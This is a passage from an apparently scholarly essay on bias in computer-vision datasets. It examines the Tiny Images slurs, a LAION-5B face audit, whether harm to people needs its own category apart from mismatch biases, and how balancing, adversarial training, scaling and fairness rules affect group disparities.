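Twelve years after Tiny Images was released, *Large datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) reported that the dataset's list of nouns had brought in racist and misogynistic slurs as categories, with pictures of real people as examples. Nearly 2,000 pictures were labeled with the N-word, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. The Register's *MIT apologizes, permanently pulls offline huge dataset* reported that the pictures under one insult for women included a mother holding her baby.

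Torralba told The Register that his laboratory had not known about these labels. "It is clear that we should have manually screened them," he said. At first he expected to remove the offending material and keep the rest. The creators then decided to withdraw the dataset for good and asked other researchers to delete their copies. The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020) quotes their explanation that the pictures were too small for people to recognise reliably, so offensive ones might remain even if someone inspected all 80 million.

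The slurs among the category names would have been much easier to find than the offensive pictures. The dataset had tens of thousands of nouns, and the ImageNet audit shows that a dozen people can read through thousands. A search for known slurs would have taken minutes. None of the methods for measuring dataset bias would have found the slurs, because those methods compare pictures and scores, which a slur among the labels does not change.

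Tiny Images had label bias. Yang and colleagues note that search engines of that period were only about 10% accurate. The makers of CIFAR-10, a standard test set drawn from Tiny Images, relabeled its pictures because the original labels were unreliable. But correcting the labels would not have ended the harm from the slurs, and might have made it worse. The Register reported that the pictures under the N-word included both Black people and monkeys. Making this category "accurate" would mean removing the monkeys and adding more Black people.

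The people in the pictures were also harmed in a way unrelated to accuracy. About 23% of the pictures showed people, and nobody had asked for their consent. Prabhu and Birhane used a face search service on pictures from ImageNet and could easily identify women whom strangers had photographed on beaches. The small size of the pictures in Tiny Images probably made identification harder, but the pictures were still used as examples of an insult.

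Withdrawing one dataset does not remove unsafe labels from others. Yang and colleagues had marked 1,593 categories as unsafe, and Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of them in Tencent's ML-Images, another dataset based on WordNet. There is less evidence that such labels affect what programs do. The clearest example is ImageNet Roulette, an experiment that let people submit photographs to a network trained on ImageNet's person categories. The Register reported that some people received racist and offensive descriptions of their own faces.

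### LAION-5B and the limits of automatic audits

Web-scale datasets have since taken automatic collection much further. LAION-5B has billions of pictures with their captions from the web, so nobody chose its vocabulary. As with Tiny Images, its makers took it offline after researchers reported harmful content, in this case in 2023, but they released a cleaned version in 2024.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used the cleaned version for their 2026 audit. They started with about a million web addresses and could still download 46% of the pictures, which supplied the study's roughly 80,000 faces. They calculate a margin of error of about half a percentage point for the smaller of the dataset's two parts, but this covers only random sampling error. If pictures of some groups disappear from the web faster than pictures of others, the surviving 46% will misrepresent the original dataset by more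 than that margin.

FairFace and DeepFace, the two programs that estimated age, gender and race, agreed on the general pattern described above. Both classified 50% to 60% of the faces as white. Women were relatively common among younger adults and scarce among older ones, with the shift at about age 30 in FairFace's estimates and 40 in DeepFace's.

FairFace put the share of men among LAION's faces at 57% to 61%, and DeepFace put it at more than 70%. On their own test sets, FairFace identifies gender correctly 94% of the time and DeepFace 97.4%. If they were as accurate on LAION's faces, they would disagree on at most 6% + 2.6% = 8.6% of them, so their estimates would differ by at most 8.6 points. The actual gap is more than 9 points, so at least one of the programs must be less accurate on LAION than on its own test set. Torralba and Efros measured this kind of failure to generalise in 2011,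 and here it affects a tool used to measure bias.

Errors in estimating race are larger and uneven. FairFace is right about 93.7% of white people and 75.4% of others. Suppose it labels 55% of the faces as white. If it never mistakes anyone else for white, the true share is 0.55 / 0.937, or about 59%. If all its errors on other people consist of calling them white, the true share w satisfies

0.937w + 0.246(1 − w) = 0.55,

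which gives about 44%. Either way white people are the largest group, but the audit cannot show that they are a majority. For smaller groups, even the direction can be uncertain. DeepFace's results suggest that Black women are underrepresented among the faces, while FairFace's suggest that they are slightly overrepresented.

The audit's standard for race is an equal share for each of six categories, about 16%. In the social bias notation, this standard is a choice of s, the world as it should be, and not a measurement of p. East and Southeast Asians, one of the six categories, are more than a quarter of the world's population, so a dataset in which they had exactly a sixth of the faces would meet the audit's standard and still underrepresent them. White people's share of the faces exceeds both an equal share and their share of the world's population, so for them the audit is good evidence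 of selection bias if the dataset is meant to represent people in general.

More accurate programs would narrow these ranges, but they would still sort faces into the categories their makers chose. A person of mixed descent, for example, has to go into one of six groups. Expressions are also hard to interpret, since a person can smile without being happy. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues recommend checking the programs against what people say about themselves, which would require finding and asking the people in the pictures.

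## The argument that harm to people needs its own category

Better data might have corrected most of the errors reported in Gender Shades, but accurate labelling could not have made the slurs in Tiny Images acceptable. Contrasts like this suggest that harm to people needs its own category, separate from the four dataset biases.

1. Each of the four biases is a mismatch between a dataset and its target world.
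2. Some mismatches harm nobody.
3. Some harms involve no mismatch.
4. Mismatch and harm can therefore occur separately, so a catalogue of mismatches is not a catalogue of harms.

The argument needs both of its middle premises, that some mismatches are harmless and that some harms involve no mismatch. If every harm involved a mismatch, social bias would just be one kind of dataset bias. If every mismatch did harm, all dataset bias would be a moral problem. The conclusion is about what can happen, so it allows that mismatch and harm often occur together in pictures of people.

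Torralba and Efros wrote their 2011 catalogue to explain why programs did badly on unfamiliar datasets, so it did not need to mention harm, and the argument for a separate category is not a criticism of it. The argument matters to anyone who uses the catalogue as a complete guide to what can be wrong with a dataset.

### Who draws the line

Liu and He distinguish the two kinds of bias in one paragraph of their 2024 paper. They study how well datasets represent the real world, which they say is different from "social and stereotypical bias". Their example is a simple dataset of indoor furniture, which they call mostly free of social bias but extremely unrepresentative of the world.

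This commits them to the first two premises, but they give no example of a dataset that represents the world faithfully and still does harm. They say that researchers can detect social bias within a single dataset, but this leaves open whether the bias would remain if the dataset matched the world. They conclude only that the two notions are "related but emphasize different aspects".

Their own examples also show that the two notions overlap. They count the geographic skew that Shankar and colleagues measured as social bias, but a dataset that takes nearly half its pictures from the United States is also unrepresentative of the world.

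Zeng and colleagues claim less. They say in a footnote that social bias is "related to, but different from" the bias they study, but give no example. Elsewhere they describe the neglect of some regions as a problem of social fairness, and say that such problems can leave models unable to generalise well. Torralba and Efros inferred dataset bias from the same symptom, poor generalisation. Both papers draw the distinction to limit their scope, which doesn't require the full argument.

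Other researchers, including Mitchell and colleagues and Suresh and Guttag, claim that harm can occur without a mismatch. Alice Xiang (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, writes that a globally representative dataset "simply ensures that the mirror is not warped", and that the injustices of the real world will still appear in it. The full argument combines claims that different people made for different purposes.

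### Whether the four biases are all mismatches

Selection, capture and negative set bias are mismatches almost by definition, but label bias is less clearly one. Torralba and Efros said it arises partly because categories are "often poorly defined". If nobody can say what a category covers, the dataset has no correct labels to depart from.

Specifying the task can define the target, as when a program has to predict whether people will say "grass" or "lawn". A poorly defined category therefore means that no one has specified the target, and it becomes a mismatch only after someone does.

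Another question is how neutral the idea of a mismatch is. Torralba and Efros took the target to be the surroundings that people typically encounter, but these differ greatly between people. Some of the toothbrushes in Dollar Street were in homes without a bathroom, which is typical for the families who live there. Choosing "the visual world" as a target therefore means deciding, knowingly or not, whose surroundings count.

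Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021), in *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, examined how the makers of 113 computer vision datasets described their work. They concluded that the makers valued universality over fitting a dataset to a particular task, place or audience, and impartiality over acknowledging the social and political influences on how people understand the world. Scheuerman and colleagues argue that when makers leave such choices unstated, other people are more likely to see the dataset as a natural reflection of the world.

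The choice of target population can also determine whether a dataset counts as biased, as with the car trained in Pittsburgh. If a company trains a face recognition program on pictures that match its present customers, most of whom have lighter skin, the dataset has no selection bias relative to those customers but may have some relative to the national population. The company's choice of target may deserve moral criticism.

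This weakens any claim that dataset bias is purely technical, but it doesn't refute the first premise. Once someone has chosen a target, whether the dataset matches it is a factual question. People who think the company chose the wrong target can still agree that its pictures match its customers.

### Mismatches that harm nobody

One harmless mismatch is enough to establish the second premise, and the mugs with their handles on the right are a better example than furniture. They misrepresent the world's kitchens, but it is hard to name a group that they demean or disadvantage. Furniture differs between rich and poor homes, so a program trained only on pictures from wealthy homes might work badly for everyone else, which is probably why Liu and He wrote "mostly".

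A mismatch can also do serious harm without being a social bias. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators reported that the software "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". In *Lines of Sight* (2020), Hanna, Denton and colleagues use the case to argue that a test with few jaywalkers gives a misleading estimate of how a car will perform.

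The investigators' finding was about the software's design, so it doesn't establish that a gap in the data caused Herzberg's death. But Saenko warned of such a gap, which could kill someone. A car that failed to recognise jaywalkers would endanger people whatever their sex or skin colour. This would be social bias only if some group were at greater risk, for example because its members lived where there were few crossings. "Harm to people" is therefore a wider category than social bias.

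Some researchers seem to accept that mismatches can be harmless while treating social bias as a kind of dataset bias. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, calls biases undesirable when they correlate with "sensitive protected attributes" such as race, gender or age. On a simple reading, social bias is the part of dataset bias that involves those attributes and needs no category of its own. But the survey also warns about models that learn "inherent correlations" with those attributes, as distinct from spurious ones. If an inherent correlation exists in the world, a faithful dataset will contain it, and the harm will not depend on a mismatch.

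### Harms that involve no mismatch

The best evidence for the third premise concerns consent. In 2018 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset meant to help researchers check their models for bias. As Xiang recounts, IBM took a diverse set of faces from permissively licensed Flickr photographs and added labels for relevant features. Plaintiffs sued IBM under an Illinois privacy law, alleging that it had processed people's biometric information without proper consent. They also sued Microsoft and Google, which had used the dataset, and IBM withdrew it.

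IBM had tried to make its pictures more diverse, a standard remedy for selection bias, but adding more faces in the same way would only have given more people grounds for complaint. Other datasets of Flickr photos showing people have stayed available without lawsuits, so legal outcomes are a poor guide to which datasets wrong people most.

A dataset can be equally representative with or without the consent of the people shown in it. Two datasets could contain exactly the same pictures and labels, even if everyone shown in one agreed to take part and the makers of the other took the pictures without asking. The distribution q would be identical, so comparing it with any target world would give the same result for both. If taking the pictures without asking was wrong, no measure of mismatch can detect that wrong.

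Failing to get consent is nevertheless a poor example of social bias, because a company that asks nobody treats every group alike. Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, name privacy and bias as separate concerns. They also note that datasets scraped without consent lack information that researchers need to evaluate fairness. For example, dataset makers who never contact the people pictured cannot ask their age or gender.

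The case for a separate category of social bias must therefore rest on other examples, such as a dataset that accurately records an unequal society or a label that is accurate but demeaning. Critics can respond by widening the definitions of the four biases to cover these examples, or by changing the target world so that the examples count as mismatches.

### Widening the four definitions

Fabbrizzi and colleagues take the first course. They build on the 2011 catalogue but redefine its terms to include discrimination against people.

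| Bias | As Torralba and Efros described it | As Fabbrizzi and colleagues define it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Datasets favour particular kinds of image | Any disparity or association that arises from how subjects enter the dataset |
| Capture, which becomes "framing" | Photographers tend to show objects in similar ways | Any association or disparity that can convey different messages, or that comes from how someone composed the picture |
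| Label | Categories are poorly defined, and labellers differ | Errors measured against a ground truth, or categories that are poorly defined or "inappropriate" |

These three headings cover 18 narrower biases, many of them from statistics, health research and psychology. "Apprehension bias", for example, occurs when people behave differently because they know someone is photographing them. "Stereotyping" has its own entry as a form of framing bias, with female nurses and male surgeons as the example.

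They changed the definition of selection bias because a common one refers to a systematic difference from the population of interest, and a face dataset can have the same ethnic mix as the population but still produce a program that works badly for small groups. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of the population and 500 of the 10,000 faces in a dataset. If a program's error rate for each group depends only on the number n of pictures of that group, and is proportional to n^(−0.3), the minority's error rate will be (9,500/500)^0.3, or about 2.4, times the majority's.

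This exaggerates the effect, since real programs learn something about one group from pictures of another. But the dataset matches the population, so it has no selection bias in the 2011 sense. Fabbrizzi and colleagues can count it as biased only if they judge it by whether the program works equally well for everyone, which is a standard of fairness. A dataset with equal numbers from each group may not meet that standard either. Fabbrizzi and colleagues cite research suggesting that a group can remain harder to recognise in balanced data if its members' appearance varies more, for example because of hairstyles or make-up.

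Fabbrizzi and colleagues' best example of framing bias comes from a study of pictures that accompanied articles about obesity on major American news sites between 2002 and 2009. The pictures left out the heads of 59% of the obese people, compared with 6% of the people who were not overweight. They showed only the abdomen of 52% of the obese people and of none of the others. This is capture bias in the original sense, because the pictures don't show people as we normally see them. Fabbrizzi and colleagues also say that the pictures stigmatise people, which is a judgement about the message the pictures convey.

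The word "inappropriate" in the definition of label bias introduces the clearest new standard. The 2011 examples, "grass" and "lawn", concern unclear boundaries between categories, and a test for unclear boundaries would not rule out a slur that labellers applied consistently.

Some categories are also inappropriate for factual reasons. Fabbrizzi and colleagues discuss programs that supposedly recognise criminality or sexual orientation from people's faces. If faces don't reveal these things, the programs can't measure them, whatever anyone's moral views. But a program that could reliably identify gay people would be dangerous in a country that punishes homosexuality. The word "inappropriate" covers both objections, although better measurement could answer only the factual one.

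The extended catalogue also includes "contextual bias", a statistical pattern that can be harmless or harmful. The term comes from *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, which gives the example of microwave ovens. Most pictures of them also show a kitchen, so a program may learn to rely on the fridge and the sink. Fabbrizzi and colleagues redefine the term for groups of people, such as women shown in household settings and men shown at work. A researcher could measure both kinds of association with the same formula, but the result would not show that only the second matters to people's standing.

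The extended catalogue is a useful checklist for looking for both kinds of problem at once. But it includes social bias only by adding standards that the 2011 definitions lacked, so it supports the argument for a separate category more than it refutes it. Fabbrizzi and colleagues also trace how bias enters pictures over six stages, starting with the real world, where they place "historical discrimination". They write that this can become selection and framing bias unless someone counters it. Under the 2011 definitions, a dataset that recorded the discrimination faithfully would have neither kind of bias.

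### Making a just world the target

The other reply keeps the definitions but changes the target, so that social bias also counts as a mismatch between a dataset and its target. Torralba and Efros let the target depend on an observer and a task, so a dataset maker could choose s, the world as it should be, instead of p. With that target, if half of all nurses would be men in a just world, a dataset in which 80% of the nurses are women has a selection bias of 30 percentage points. A slur used as a label is a label bias, because people in a just world wouldn't use it.

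The difficulty is saying what s is. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) separates people's beliefs about the world from the methods that follow from those beliefs. One such belief, "what you see is what you get", is that the available measurements reflect people's real abilities. The paper shows that only strong assumptions of this kind let a method guarantee fairness, in the sense that people with similar abilities get similar decisions.

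Hertweck and colleagues develop the idea with a hiring example, in which an employer judges applicants by their CVs, and 60% of applicants from one group have strong CVs, compared with 40% from another. The groups may really differ in ability. They may be equally able, but the CVs understate one group's ability. Or they may have been born with the same potential and then had unequal schooling. The CVs are the same in each case, so the employer cannot tell from the data which description is true, or whether to aim for equal results.

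One might hope that knowing the cause would settle what to do. Hertweck and colleagues consider statistical parity, the requirement that a program select people from each group at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A ≠ a),

where Ŷ = 1 means that the program selects someone and A is the person's group. A natural rule is to require parity exactly when the differences between groups come from injustice or faulty measurement. They construct two counterexamples to this rule and conclude that knowing whether the differences are just isn't enough. People could therefore agree about which inequalities are unjust and still disagree about what s should be.

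Computer-generated pictures make this a practical problem, because their makers can create any world they like. Xiang compares the task to asking an artist to draw all of humankind. The artist might vary the skin tones and facial features but give everyone a similar build, similar clothes and a middle-class American home. A dataset made this way could match its target in every respect its makers thought to specify, but reflect their habits in all the others.

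A just world can also be a bad target for the people whom injustice affects. Suppose that nobody in a just world would live on less than $50 a month. Including the poorest homes in Dollar Street would then count as selection bias. But a program trained without those homes would probably work even worse for the families who live in such homes now. The makers need p to serve those families and a moral standard to judge whether the pictures demean them.

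Substituting s for p is therefore possible, but it moves the moral choice into the definition of the target, where it is easier to overlook. "Selection bias" would then cover both an excess of racing cars, which someone can establish by counting, and an excess of female nurses, which requires an argument about justice. Separate names make clear which kind of evidence a claim needs. The substitution also doesn't account for consent, because two datasets with the same q are equally far from s even if only one was collected with the consent of the people pictured.

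### Causes and harms as two classifications

Even if the argument succeeds, harm need not become a fifth item after negative set bias. The four biases classify faults by where they enter a dataset, while lists of harms describe what happens to people. Wang and colleagues, for example, sort the harms of image captions by their effects.

A case can belong to both classifications. If harm were a fifth item, someone checking a dataset would have to file the headless photographs under either capture bias or harm, when they plainly belong under both. The table treats the two questions separately. The example of doctors is hypothetical.

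| Where the fault enters | A case that harms nobody | A case that harms people | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Too many racing cars | Too few darker-skinned faces for a program to work well on them | Allocative |
| Capture | Mug handles on the right | Obese people shown without heads | Representational |
| Label | "Grass" and "lawn" for the same thing | A religious group's wedding clothes labelled "costume" | Representational |
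| Negative set | Few pictures of water without boats | Pictures of "not a doctor" that mostly show women | Representational |
| None of the four | Microwaves shown in kitchens as often as they are found there | Accurate tags that give men's jobs and women's looks | Representational |

Wang and colleagues also distinguish the people in a picture from the people who read its caption, and study only harm to the people in the picture. Selection and capture bias can be measured without this distinction, by comparing only a dataset and its target, but describing harm requires identifying who suffers it.

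The last row of the table is the weak point of this scheme, because "none of the four" covers very different things. An unequal society, a choice about which facts to mention and a failure to ask permission have little in common except that they aren't mismatches. Explaining harm requires a longer list of causes than the one from 2011. Fabbrizzi and colleagues supply part of that list with their six stages, which include the editing and circulation of pictures before anyone collects them. Even so, the two-way scheme fits the evidence better than a fifth item would, and "a category of its own" is best understood in terms of that scheme.

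### Whether "bias" is too narrow a word

Some critics make the opposite objection, that a category of social bias leaves out too much. Gebru and Denton (2024), in *Beyond Fairness in Computer Vision*, argue that researchers in the field have mostly discussed harm in terms of fairness, which reveals only "a narrow segment of the harms". Their scheme includes representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms, as well as interpersonal harms and harms to social systems, such as worsening existing inequalities.

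Comparing error rates between groups can miss harms such as surveillance. A government could use a face recognition program with the same very low error rate for every group to identify everyone at a protest. Making the program more accurate would make the surveillance more effective. Gebru and Denton accept that changes to data can prevent some harms. For instance, removing hate speech from a captioning dataset reduces the risk that a model will write hateful captions. But they think many harms have no purely technical remedy, and they want researchers to consider not building some systems.

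Kinjal Dave objects to the word "bias" in an essay for Data & Society, a research institute. In social psychology, she writes, the term grew out of Walter Lippmann's idea of the stereotype, which he described in 1922 as a distorted picture in a person's mind. She argues that calling an algorithm biased therefore treats it as a flawed individual, although institutions such as schools, businesses and governments use algorithms. She prefers terms such as "institutional racism", which Kwame Ture and Charles Hamilton coined in 1967 for the racially unequal results of accepted social and political institutions.

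Dave's history doesn't apply to dataset bias, which takes its meaning from statistics, and social bias doesn't have to involve anyone's prejudice, as the Toronto schools that assigned pupils alphabetically showed. But her criticism identifies a real limitation, which is that a pattern in a dataset isn't enough to determine which institution will use the data or what power it has over the people shown. Dave also writes that people are "not equally concerned about all biases for the same reasons", which is a good reason to put racism in a separate category from a bias in images of mugs.

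Hanna and colleagues are more concerned about the remedies that talk of bias encourages. If the problem is that a dataset has too few pictures of some group, the obvious solution is to collect more. They call this a "logic of accumulation", under which only the companies that already hold the most data seem able to make fair systems. They cite IBM's collection of faces from Flickr as an example.

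Comparisons between groups still have value. Gender Shades, which Gebru co-wrote, depended on them, and she and Denton still call the fairness approach useful. The term "social bias" also has a practical advantage over broader terms such as "oppression", because someone who claims social bias identifies a group, a pattern and a standard that other people can examine. But Hanna and colleagues ask whether the people in a dataset can opt out and whether its makers paid the annotators fairly, and nobody can answer either question from the pictures and labels alone.

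## What the distinction changes in repairing and auditing datasets

In the earlier example of nurses, moving an accurate dataset towards equal numbers of women and men makes it less representative of the world in order to meet a moral standard. Whether that is a good decision depends on how it affects people. It therefore helps to ask which problem each common remedy for bias addresses.

### Balancing men and women

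Balancing a dataset means changing it so that each label appears equally often with each group. This seems a natural way to reduce bias amplification, because if half the cooks are men, answering "woman" for every unclear picture of a cook doesn't improve a program's accuracy. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested balancing on the COCO and imSitu datasets.

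Most of Wang and colleagues' programs named only objects or activities, so they needed a way to detect gender in answers that never mention it. Their measure, leakage, uses a second program, called an attacker, to predict whether a picture shows a man or a woman from its labels alone, such as "handbag" and "umbrella". They tested it on equal numbers of pictures of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Dataset leakage, λ_D, is the attacker's accuracy when given the dataset's own labels, and model leakage, λ_M, is the accuracy of another attacker given the recognition program's output.

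A program that makes many mistakes gives an attacker poorer information, which could hide its bias. To allow for this, the researchers changed correct labels at random until they were only as accurate as the program's answers, and measured leakage again. Amplification is

Δ = λ_M(a) − λ_D(a),

where a is the program's accuracy, measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If Δ is positive, the program's output reveals more about gender than equally inaccurate labels with random errors.

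| Training data | Pictures | Dataset leakage | Dataset leakage at the program's accuracy | Model leakage | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7 | 60.5 | 70.5 | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2 | 52.9 | 63.2 | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3 | 56.5 | 76.9 | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0 | 53.2 | 74.8 | 21.6 |

Balancing left almost no link between the labels and gender, but it did not reduce amplification. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because dataset makers can balance only what they have labelled. Suppose a dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, and many of these pictures also include unlabelled children. A program may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women in the dataset as a whole, the program will then report cooking too often for women.

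Balancing reduced model leakage on COCO by about seven points. The size of Δ is uncertain because the attacker on the program received a graded score for every category, while the attacker on the dataset received only yes-or-no labels. Graded scores carry more information, which may account for part of the amplification in every row.

The cost was high. Balancing COCO meant discarding nearly three-quarters of the pictures, and the program's F1 score fell from 53.8 to 42.9.

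### Removing the signs of gender

If unlabelled cues cause the trouble, another approach is to remove them from the information a program uses. Wang and colleagues trained their recognition program together with a critic, a program that predicts gender from the first program's internal representation of the picture. Training minimised

recognition loss − k × critic's loss,

where k sets how much weight the critic gets. The result is best when the first program recognises the activity and the critic can only guess. Amplification fell from 9.9 to 4.6 on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu, while the F1 score dropped by only 1.2 points on COCO and 2.3 on imSitu. Covering every person in COCO with a black box reduced amplification to 5.3 but cost 12 points. The correction that Zhao and colleagues had applied to a program's answers did not reduce this kind of amplification at all.

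Some leakage remained even with the critic. To find where signs of gender occur, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, removed most of the information from each picture and trained a classifier to tell "male" pictures from "female" ones. They measured its success by AUC, here the chance that a random "female" picture gets a higher "female" score than a random "male" one. Guessing gives 50%. These are some of the results for COCO.

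| Information available to the classifier | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4 |
| The picture with each person's exact shape blacked out | 79.6 |
| A list of the labelled objects | 75.4 |
| The person's silhouette alone | 74.8 |
| The picture with a black rectangle over each person | 70.8 |
| The person's pose, centred and resized | 58.0 |
| The average colour of the picture | 58.0 |

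Meister and colleagues think a picture's average colour, which is just three numbers, helps a classifier predict gender because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups, generally of people with lighter skin. Some cues appear in more than one dataset. A classifier trained on COCO images with rectangles covering the people scored 60.7% on OpenImages, so a cross-dataset test might not expose a classifier that relied on such cues.

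The researchers also applied a version of the critic method directly to images and checked which pixels it removed. Of these, 76.8% were in the background, and they concluded that the method mostly erases the scene instead of the person. But people took up 13% to 18% of the picture on average in COCO's training images, so removing pixels at random would probably have taken an even larger share from the background. The method does seem to concentrate on people, though it still erased about a fifth of the background, including things a program may need to recognise objects.

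Meister and colleagues conclude that removing every sign of gender from a dataset is largely infeasible, but they do not claim that every sign is harmful. They advise dataset makers to decide which signs are acceptable for a particular use and to measure a program's performance separately for each group. A classifier can use grass to predict "male", but this does not show that the correlation misrepresents the world or demeans anyone.

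### Enlarging the dataset

Collecting more data in the same way does not correct a biased distribution. Abeba Birhane and her co-authors found that some social biases can grow with the size of the dataset. Their paper *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared CLIP models trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, which have 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs. The models matched each portrait from the Chicago Face Database to one of several descriptions, including "human being", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

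With the larger dataset, a model chose "human being" 9.4% of the time, down from 18.6%. It matched 41.3% of Black women's portraits with "criminal", up from 21.2%. For Black men, the average score for "criminal", on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.22 to 0.65.

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues tested more models in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024). According to Girrbach and colleagues' summary of the results, with more data, larger models became 65% more likely to label a Black man "criminal" and 69% more likely to label a Latino man that way, while some smaller models became less likely to do so.

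No amount of data could make "criminal" a correct label for a portrait. Developers who build a service on a model that gives this label can remove the word from the list of choices, but the association between Black faces and crime would remain in the model and could affect other tasks.

Size may not have caused the increase, because the two LAION datasets are separate collections and can differ in content as well as size. The experiment with up to 100 billion pairs, described earlier, avoided this problem by taking random samples from one collection, but it did not test this kind of labelling.

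Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, made a broader comparison of 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They used association tests, which measure whether a model places one group nearer than another to pleasant things. For each picture or word w, s(w) is its average similarity to pleasant items minus its average similarity to unpleasant ones. The strength of the association is

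d = (mean of s for group X − mean of s for group Y) / standard deviation of s over both groups.

The choice of dataset had a significant effect on d, but dataset size and model size did not. The largest increase came with data that a neural network had filtered to improve accuracy. Models trained on these data had a d about 0.61 higher than models trained on CC12M, a smaller dataset whose makers had replaced people's names with a general word.

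That figure combines tests on race, gender and age with eight tests, out of 26 in total, that compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons. Preferring flowers to insects harms nobody, so 0.61 does not measure added prejudice. The result is good evidence that filtering for accuracy changes what models associate with pleasantness, but weaker evidence about how much worse this makes the models for any group of people.

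### Thirteen methods compared on seven datasets

Researchers have also proposed many training methods to reduce gaps in performance between groups. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compares 13 of them in a benchmark called NH-Fair. A method can close a gap by making a program perform worse for the group it used to serve well, or for everyone, so NH-Fair tests whether a method reduces the gap without increasing the error for any group.

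The baseline for this comparison is an ordinary program with carefully chosen training settings. Tan and colleagues argue that earlier papers often compared new methods with poorly tuned programs, which were easy to beat. Most of the specialised methods did not reliably beat the well-tuned baseline.

RandAugment was the only method that met the no-harm condition on all seven datasets. It randomly alters the training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, and its inventors did not design it for fairness. Tan and colleagues recommend trying this kind of alteration before specialised methods.

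RandAugment takes little compute and raised overall performance on every dataset, but it narrowed the gap between groups on only two. On FairFace, for example, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 68.4% while the gap grew from 0.9 to 1.4 points. The method mostly improved results for all groups, which is useful but doesn't remove the original disparity between them.

Two other methods did more to narrow the gap. FSCL trains a program to represent pictures with the same label similarly, whichever group they show. It narrowed the gap on five datasets and reduced accuracy on the other two. GapReg penalises the gap directly during training. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, it narrowed the gap from 6.8 to 5.9 points. But the levelling-down objection applies to this result, because accuracy fell for both groups, including from 83.8% to 83.2% for the group on which the baseline was already less accurate.

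One of the seven datasets, Waterbirds, contains no labels for groups of people. Its training pictures mostly show water birds on water and land birds on land, so a program can learn to rely on the background, as in the earlier example of boats. Researchers often use Waterbirds to test fairness methods, and Tan and colleagues warn that this can make a method look more effective than it is.

By their figures, a method called DFR raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 85.6% to 89.8% and halved the gap. But it narrowed the gap on only one of the six datasets that label groups of people, by 0.02 points. This is probably because Waterbirds has one strong misleading cue, whereas Meister and colleagues found signs of gender in almost everything they examined. A method that fixes a dataset bias may therefore do little to reduce a social one, even when the formulas for the two look alike.

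Tan and colleagues also tested models that answer questions about pictures, and larger versions did not reliably have smaller gaps. For LLaVA-1.6, the average gap over five datasets rose from 3.9 points in the smallest version to 7.3 in the largest. These are older models, and the average includes Waterbirds, so the figures are weak evidence of how fair the best current models are to people.

### How faulty data can defeat a fairness rule

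A developer can require a program's decisions to satisfy a fairness rule instead of changing the data. The developer usually checks the rule against the dataset's own labels, which may be wrong. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) examines the consequences for a firm that accepts everyone whose score is above a threshold, which can differ between two groups. The firm learns its thresholds from faulty data and then applies them to people whose details are accurate.

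| Rule | What must be equal for both groups | If the data label some qualified members of the disadvantaged group "unqualified" | If the data label some unqualified members of the advantaged group "qualified" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of people accepted | Holds | Holds |
| True positive parity | Share of qualified people accepted | Holds | Usually fails |
| False positive parity | Share of unqualified people accepted | Fails | Holds |

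To illustrate the first kind of error, suppose the disadvantaged group has 100 qualified and 100 unqualified people, and a threshold accepts 80 of the qualified and 20 of the unqualified. The data wrongly label a random 20 of the qualified people "unqualified". Of the 80 still labelled "qualified", the threshold accepts 64, which is 80% as before, so true positive parity is unaffected. But the "unqualified" label now covers 120 people, and the threshold accepts 36 of them (20 who are unqualified and 16 who are mislabelled), or 30%, up from 20%.

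The disadvantaged group's actual false positive rate is 20%, but it appears to be 30% in the data. If the other group's rate is also 20%, false positive parity already holds, but the firm will see a violation. It may try to restore parity by raising the disadvantaged group's threshold, which would turn away more qualified people.

If annotators labelling images fail to recognise some female doctors as doctors, a program that correctly identifies them will be wrongly counted as raising false alarms about women. Training the program to equalise false alarms between women and men could then make it overlook female doctors.

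People can also be worse off even when a fairness rule is met. With the first kind of error, demographic parity and true positive parity still hold, but the firm's best thresholds rise for both groups, so it accepts fewer people from each.

Errors in measuring people, as opposed to labelling them, generally break all three rules. Suppose the training data record every score in one group five points too low, and the firm sets a threshold that accepts 50% of each group in those records. When it later measures scores correctly, more than 50% of the underscored group will pass, and acceptance rates will no longer be equal. This error favours the group, but others can harm it. If the firm keeps using the faulty measurement, as with a camera that always underexposes dark faces, acceptance rates can stay equal.

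Liao and Naghizadeh found that their results mostly held on credit and income data, but did not test image recognition. Their mathematics also assumes a single score for each person. The practical lesson for images is to find out which errors a dataset is likely to contain before choosing a fairness rule, because even a morally well-justified rule may not have the intended effect.

### REVISE

An audit can avoid some of these mistakes by measuring patterns first and judging them afterwards. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a free tool of the same name that measures patterns in a dataset's objects, people and geography.

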